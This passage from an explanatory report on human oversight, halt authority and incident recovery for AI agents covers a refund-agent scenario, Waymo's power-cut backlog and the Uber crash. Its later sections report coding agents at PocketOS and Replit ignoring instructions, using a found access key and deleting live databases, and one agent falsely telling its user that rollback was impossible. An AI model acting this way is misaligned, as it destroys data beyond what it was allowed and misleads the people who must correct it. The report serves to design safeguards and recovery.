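| More than 30 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When a reviewer is busy 97% of the time, shoppers wait an hour for a decision that takes two minutes, though a manager may like seeing the reviewer so busy. The reviewer can't use quiet spells to work on cases that haven't arrived, so each busy spell leaves a backlog and hardly any spare time to clear it.

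These are long-run averages. At 29 arrivals an hour, the queue would take days of continuous work to reach its average length, so delays are shorter for a reviewer who starts each morning with nothing waiting. A second reviewer sharing the queue cuts the average from an hour to less than 3 minutes.

The shop's clerk has more spare capacity. She gets 40 large refunds in an eight-hour day, or 5 an hour, and at five minutes each she could handle 12. The average refund takes about 9 minutes, including the wait. Around 3% still take more than half an hour, so about once a day a case will pass to the second clerk even though nobody has done anything wrong.

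The model also assumes that cases arrive independently, but they don't when a manufacturer recalls a 300-dollar coffee machine. If the recall brings in 20 large refunds an hour for three hours, the clerk falls 24 cases behind and needs nearly three and a half hours to catch up after arrivals return to normal.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The driverless taxi company Waymo had a much larger surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer.

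According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that some lights failed as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to rise far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

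Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which covers stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The delays mattered most to the emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed them. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually.

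The city also had trouble reaching anyone who could help. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost immediately. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that he asked the chief executive to take the cars off the streets. A dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a taxi should have been able to reach someone as quickly as the mayor did.

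Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about one for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal day. If one car in ten asked for help at once, those 70 people would have 300 requests to handle. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

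Some of the waiting cars then blocked other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

Stopping to ask is usually the cautious choice, as it is for most refunds, but stopping in the middle of an intersection created a new hazard. An escalation path therefore has to specify what the system does while it waits, and someone has to check whether that is still safe when a hundred requests are queued.

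Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. At the hearing, Waymo's staff said the company didn't cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. They also said the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. The hearing also covered a triage system and better training for hotline staff, but SFCTA notes that the company declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

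Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University would also require extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A fault shared by 3,000 cars produces far more simultaneous requests for help than one shared by 300, which supports their proposals.

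### Who takes the blame

Waymo accepted responsibility for its poor communication that evening. After other accidents, people have blamed whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

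One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. They misjudged the level because the other tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

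Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a crumple zone, and expects them mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technician had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. The operator's position also matters. At Three Mile Island, the staff could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

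She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), later published its final findings, which provide a test of her idea. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking to make a crash less severe and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

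Uber had made the crash more likely by reducing the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB's full report also describes a simulation Uber ran with newer software, in which the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Yet within days of Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

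But Vasquez did have some control. She had a brake pedal and had been trained to watch for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. So the case doesn't fit Elish's definition well, but it does support the narrower claim that both Uber and Vasquez could have prevented the death and that the early blame went mainly to Vasquez.

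Likewise, if the shop's log holds only a clerk's name and the word "approved", she is the obvious person to blame for a bad refund. AWS recommends recording both when a request reaches the reviewer and when the reviewer answers. If the shop also recorded the length of the queue and what was on her screen, the log could show that she had 14 seconds to decide and couldn't see the order history.

### Dividing responsibility among firms

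Under IMDA's framework for agentic AI, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Singapore's government launched the framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May and added case studies from companies (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

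Elish warns against putting an overseer without power in that position. To address this, IMDA divides the work. Leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and security teams defend it and try to break it. Users follow the rules and report faults.

PwC Singapore, one of the companies in the framework, applies this to agents that draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for ensuring that it has oversight. A risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the system watches for changes to the underlying model. Staff check and approve a draft before using it. A reviewer who misses an error has still made a mistake, but someone else is accountable for whether the review was workable.

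IMDA relies mainly on contracts to divide responsibility between firms. The deployer should clarify who is responsible for what, including security, performance guarantees and data protection, and ask for controls such as logs of the agent's actions. If gaps remain, it should reconsider whether the agent fits its risk tolerance, and might use another product or give the agent less access. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a small shop probably has to accept the provider's standard contract, so limiting the agent's access may be its only practical option.

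For the refund agent, the contract should at least name an emergency contact and set a response time for nights and weekends. It should also specify whether the provider may halt the agent without waiting for the shop. If the provider sees the same trick at 50 shops overnight, waiting for all 50 owners to respond could be expensive. The contract could let the provider suspend payments at once and let each shop decide whether to restart.

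### Permission to stop

Software can route, time and record each case, and keep the agent off until someone in finance agrees to restart it. But the supervisor also needs her manager's support if she halts the agent on the busiest afternoon of the year and the alarm turns out to be false, and software can't provide that.

False alarms should be common, because halting an agent can cost far less than letting a fault continue. Suppose four shoppers complain within an hour that their refunds went to strangers. Total payouts look normal, so no limit has tripped. A real fault would cost the shop 2,500 dollars an hour, while halting the agent for an hour would cost 200 dollars in overtime and annoyed customers. Twelve halts would cost 2,400 dollars, so they would be worthwhile even if only one alarm was real. A supervisor who expects a reprimand for every false alarm will wait for more complaints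 before halting the agent.

Those who want oversight in the product can reasonably suggest that the software stop the agent at a preset limit. Nobody then has to defend the halt, because the managers agreed to it months earlier. For harms that the shop can count quickly, this is better than relying on a supervisor's courage to step in. It doesn't help with the four complaints unless someone anticipated that failure.

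The deployer therefore has to supply the authority. The shop could state in writing that no one will be penalized for a halt made in good faith, and stop judging the supervisor on how fast refunds go out. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee in its self-driving unit request a suspension of testing over a safety concern, though this is weaker than the right to impose one. It also made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, so safety staff no longer reported to the people whose work they might interrupt.

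Having one company act as both provider and deployer doesn't solve the problem either. Waymo wrote the software, employed the remote staff and could suspend its own service, but it still had too few people to answer.

Training helps, but the Uber case shows that it guarantees little. Uber's operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies and had to pass written and driving tests. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes made it easier for operators to stay attentive, which they already knew they should do.

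IMDA recommends teaching overseers how agents typically fail and giving them refresher training. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains users to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career path.

An unannounced drill tests the process for approving a halt as well as the people involved. Once a quarter, the shop's managers could send in a few invented complaints about misdirected refunds and time how long someone takes to halt the agent. If the supervisor recognises the problem in two minutes but spends 20 looking for a manager to approve the halt, more training on the software won't shorten the delay. The managers should run the next drill on a day when the supervisor is on leave, to find out whether the duty manager answers within five minutes and knows where the halt button is.

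## Who can stop the system and repair the damage?

Once someone has pressed the halt button, the agent makes no new mistakes, but a refund that went to a stranger this morning is still in the stranger's account. What the shop can do about the agent's earlier actions depends on what they were:

- Some actions are reversible, so staff can put things back exactly as they were. They can reopen an order that the agent closed by mistake, or cancel a refund that is still in the payment queue.
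- Some are only repairable. If money has gone to the wrong person, who won't return it, the shop can still pay the right one and bear the loss.
- Some are irreversible. If the agent sends a shopper's new address to a violent former partner, nothing the shop does can take it back.

An action can also move from one group to another within hours. A refund that a clerk could have cancelled at noon may be in someone's bank account by evening.

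### A runbook for a faulty update

Suppose the provider updates the agent at nine in the morning, as the shop's working day begins, and the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 8%. The shop's runbook might tell staff to take these steps:

1. Confirm the fault. Compare a few suspicious refunds with the order history and the warehouse's records, and don't rely on the agent's own explanation. If money is going out fast, halt first and confirm afterwards.
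2. Halt or restrict the agent. Stop the payments in the queue too, or they will go out after the agent has stopped. If only gift returns are going wrong, send just those to clerks.
3. Withdraw its access. Cancel the keys that let it use the payment system, in case a scheduled task or a second copy of the agent is still running.
4. Preserve the records. Save the logs, the shoppers' messages and the version numbers before anyone reinstalls the old version.
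5. Find out what the agent changed. List the refunds it paid and refused, the orders it closed and the emails it sent. Look for refunds it paid but hadn't yet recorded, because a clerk might pay them again.
6. Restore or compensate. Correct the orders, pay shoppers whose valid claims the agent refused, and ask for misdirected money back.
7. Tell those affected, including the provider, which may have other customers with the same fault.
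8. Test the repaired agent on the 200 old requests from the nightly test and on the cases it has just got wrong.
9. Return to service in stages, as in a phased deployment, and give the agent its full powers back only if errors stay low.

Article 14 will require a stop button for high-risk systems, but the button covers only part of the second step. The fifth step can take far more work. If the agent runs for four and a half hours after the update, it issues 1,125 refunds, 90 of them wrong. Checking all 1,125 at five minutes each would take about 94 hours and cost about $2,800.

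Version history could make this much cheaper. If the provider can run the old version in test mode on the same 1,125 requests, clerks need to check only the refunds on which the two versions disagree. Checking 100 of those would take a little over eight hours and cost 250 dollars. The comparison would miss about six refunds that both versions get wrong, but the shop would have had those errors under the old version too.

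### Borrowing from cybersecurity

NIST has published guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents since 1991, according to a timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to state in their policies who may disconnect or shut down equipment. It also advises them to consider writing procedures for the most common incidents, which many organisations put into playbooks.

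Nelson and colleagues tell responders to check a backup for corruption before restoring from it. A backup the shop made at noon would contain three hours of the faulty agent's records, so restoring it would bring back the wrong entries. They also point out that a quick recovery can conflict with a thorough investigation. If the provider reinstalls the old version immediately, shoppers get their refunds sooner, but engineers may no longer be able to reproduce the fault.

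The guidance also suggests that organisations consider letting outside companies contain certain incidents automatically, as the shop's contract could let its provider do.

However, the guidance covers only cybersecurity incidents, defined as events that threaten information or systems without lawful authority, or that break the law or security policies. An update that the provider installed with the shop's permission probably doesn't qualify, even if it causes large losses. The recovery steps also deal with systems and data, so the shop has to write its own rules for compensating people. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST proposed separate recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. A broken refund agent is a malfunction, but it probably falls outside that focus.

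### What each delay costs

At an error rate of 8%, the agent issues 20 wrong refunds an hour, which cost 800 dollars. Suppose the shop takes three hours to notice, another hour to get the problem to someone who may halt the agent, and half an hour to stop it and the queued payments:

| Delay | Length | Cost | Saving if the shop halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 3 hours | 2,400 dollars | 1,200 dollars |
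| Reaching someone who may halt the agent | 1 hour | 800 dollars | 400 dollars |
| Stopping the agent and the payments | 30 minutes | 400 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Total | 4 hours 30 minutes | 3,600 dollars | 1,800 dollars |

The total is about a quarter of the monthly limit of 15,000 dollars. The agent would have lost 225 dollars in that time anyway, so the update adds 3,375 dollars. In an otherwise ordinary month the shop has only 3,000 dollars to spare, so the added loss from this morning takes it over the limit. The shop would have stayed within the limit if it had stopped the agent half an hour sooner.

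Each minute of delay costs about 13 dollars, whatever the cause. The shop should therefore save the minutes that are cheapest to save, most of which fall in the three hours before anyone notices the problem. A stop button that worked instantly would save at most 400 dollars.

The alarm for total payouts wouldn't help, because it goes off at 13,000 dollars an hour and the extra errors raise payouts from 10,000 to at most 10,750. The clerk's random sample of 20 refunds a day has an 81% chance of containing at least one mistake at this error rate, but a full day's losses would total 6,400 dollars.

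A better option is for the shop to run its nightly test of 200 requests straight after an update, when it should see about 16 wrong answers instead of the usual one. If this takes 15 minutes, the shop saves 2,200 of the 3,600 dollars. The provider could also let customers run the test before the update takes effect, which would prevent the whole loss. Both approaches depend on the old requests resembling the new ones and on the shop knowing about the update.

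Some damage happens too fast for anyone to escalate it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that speed, the developer's only protection would have been to limit what the agent could delete or to keep a copy of the files.

### Working without the agent

Shoppers will keep requesting refunds while the agent is off. At 250 requests an hour and five minutes per refund, the shop would need 21 clerks to keep up, and it probably let most of them go when it bought the agent. If it can find four, they can handle 48 requests an hour, and about 1,600 shoppers would be waiting by the end of an eight-hour day.

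The managers can plan for this by setting two targets. One is the recovery time objective, which Ohio State University, following NIST, defines as how long a system can spend in recovery before the delay harms the organisation's work. With four clerks, the queue grows by about 200 people an hour, so if the managers are willing to keep 800 people waiting, they need the agent back within four hours. They would have longer with more clerks, or with a simple rule that pays small refunds once the warehouse has scanned the goods.

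NIST's *RPO* page defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data. Suppose the shop backs up its refund records at midnight and loses the database at three in the afternoon. The restored copy would lack the 1,500 refunds that the agent has paid since nine. If the agent treated those shoppers as unpaid and refunded them again, the shop would lose 60,000 dollars. With a backup every 15 minutes, the shop would lose the records of about 63 refunds at most, and could check those against the payment company's list before switching the agent back on.

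The managers can't know whether four hours is realistic until they test it. The encyclopedia article *IT disaster recovery* describes timed rehearsals that measure how long recovery takes. The shop could switch the agent off for an hour each quarter and have the four clerks work by hand. The clerks may discover that their passwords for the payment system have expired, or that nobody remembers how to split a refund between two cards, which is the kind of skill loss Bainbridge warned about.

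### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

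The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the key it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

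Railway kept its ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so they were lost too. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS went back into service with the three-month-old backup, so its newest customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

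Railway did have another copy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at a separate site. The deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the data still existed. On Sunday, Crane announced that PocketOS had its data back. Both Crane and Cooper said that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from establishing that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

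Several safeguards could have prevented the deletion or shortened the outage, and they belonged to different companies:

| Safeguard | Who could supply it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks destructive commands | Cursor | Cursor advertised this, according to Crane, but the command went through. |
| Instructions against deleting things unasked | Cursor and PocketOS | The agent had such instructions and deleted the volume anyway. |
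| A key limited to one task | Railway by offering it, PocketOS by choosing it | The key gave access to the whole account. |
| Keeping keys where the agent can't read them | PocketOS | The key was in a file that the agent could open. |
| Delayed deletion | Railway | It worked on Railway's dashboard, but not for commands from other software. |
| A recent backup stored elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS | Railway had one, but PocketOS didn't know it could use it. |
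| An emergency contact | Railway and PocketOS | Crane appealed to Railway's managers on social media. |

The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered keys with limited powers. Crane wrote that all of Railway's keys had unlimited powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either, so the account of what the agent did comes mainly from Crane.

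When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but a language model can explain an error convincingly whether or not the explanation is accurate, so the record of the command is better evidence.

Delayed deletion would probably have helped most. Crane knew about the loss within ten minutes and could have cancelled a delayed deletion with a click. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions that come from other software, which its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a week after the incident. It now also delays deleting the backups. For individual files on a volume, Railway has a delete command that does not run for an AI agent.

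The 48-hour delay can be inconvenient. In August 2026, a customer who wanted a volume deleted immediately learned that nobody at Railway could shorten it (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). Another customer, meirelon, saw a volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, so a delayed deletion needs a clear label.

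### The earlier case at Replit

Replit, which sells an AI agent for building software, had a similar failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually.

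Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company already had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. As at PocketOS, the customer had a way to recover but didn't know about it. The steps for restoring data should therefore be in a runbook, and staff should have tried them, so that they don't have to ask the agent that caused the damage.

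NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating the databases developers experiment with from those live services use. It improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. I expect the separation to help most, because an agent with no access to a live database can't delete it even if it ignores its instructions. PocketOS also had a separate test environment, but the same key gave access to both the test and live environments.

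### What a customer can buy

These cases support the view that providers should build recovery into the product. Stop controls, version history and delayed deletion are software features, so a provider that adds one protects every customer at once. PocketOS had no time to respond during the nine seconds, and no procedure of its own would have helped once the command was sent.

The shop could ask its provider to add a hold on refunds, similar to delayed deletion. If the agent holds each refund for four hours before the money leaves, a halt four and a half hours after the faulty update comes in time to prevent most of the wrong refunds. Only the 10 wrong refunds from the first half-hour have gone out, a loss of 400 dollars. The other 80 are still in the queue, where clerks can cancel them. Shoppers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive. The provider has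 to build the hold, but the shop can choose how long it lasts.

Customers still need a backup that doesn't depend on the company hosting their data. Railway's disaster backups saved PocketOS, but in October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first break-in. The intruder obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. The report doesn't describe any deletion, but an attacker with enough access could destroy a customer's data and backups together.

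A backup may also be incomplete. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. A provider can offer to copy data automatically to another company's storage, but the customer has to pay for this and occasionally check that the copies work.

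The rest of the work is even harder to buy from a provider. A provider can't supply four clerks who know the shop's returns policy, and it can't decide which of 1,600 waiting shoppers should get their money first. It could offer a practice mode for drills, but only the shop can take staff off other work to use it.

Small customers can stop a system and repair its damage more easily than they can monitor it. The owner of the small shop can process all 20 of a day's refunds by hand in an hour and 40 minutes, and storing a nightly copy of the day's refunds with another company costs very little. The large shop has far more money for recovery but can't go back to manual work without a plan.

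### Failures that nobody reports

The evidence above comes from cases that went badly enough for someone to write about them. If another customer's agent had deleted a database through Railway's dashboard that Friday, the customer could have cancelled the deletion and carried on working, and nobody would have reported it to an incident database. Incident reports therefore describe many safeguards that failed and few that worked. They also can't show how often agents cause damage, because they don't count the agents that caused none.

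Publicity also affects which failures people hear about. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway did not add a delay until after Crane's post. It is unclear whether a disaster backup could have helped this customer too.

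Other reports are hard to verify. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo complained that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to investigate a connection error. Abdelwahab says this agent submits all destructive operations for the user's review. One of these accounts may be wrong, or the user may have approved a change without understanding it.

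Records of even well-known incidents can be misleading. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, lists "significant data loss", although it is dated the day after Crane announced the recovery. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page mentions that Railway helped recover the data. Someone relying only on the OECD entry could count the loss as permanent, when it lasted less than three days.

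Providers could supply some of the missing data. Railway emails customers a restoration link when they delete a volume, so it could publish how many customers use the link. Some of them will have meant to delete the volume and then changed their minds, but the number would give a first idea of how often delayed deletion prevents a loss. The shop can also count the updates that fail its 200-request test before they reach any shoppers.
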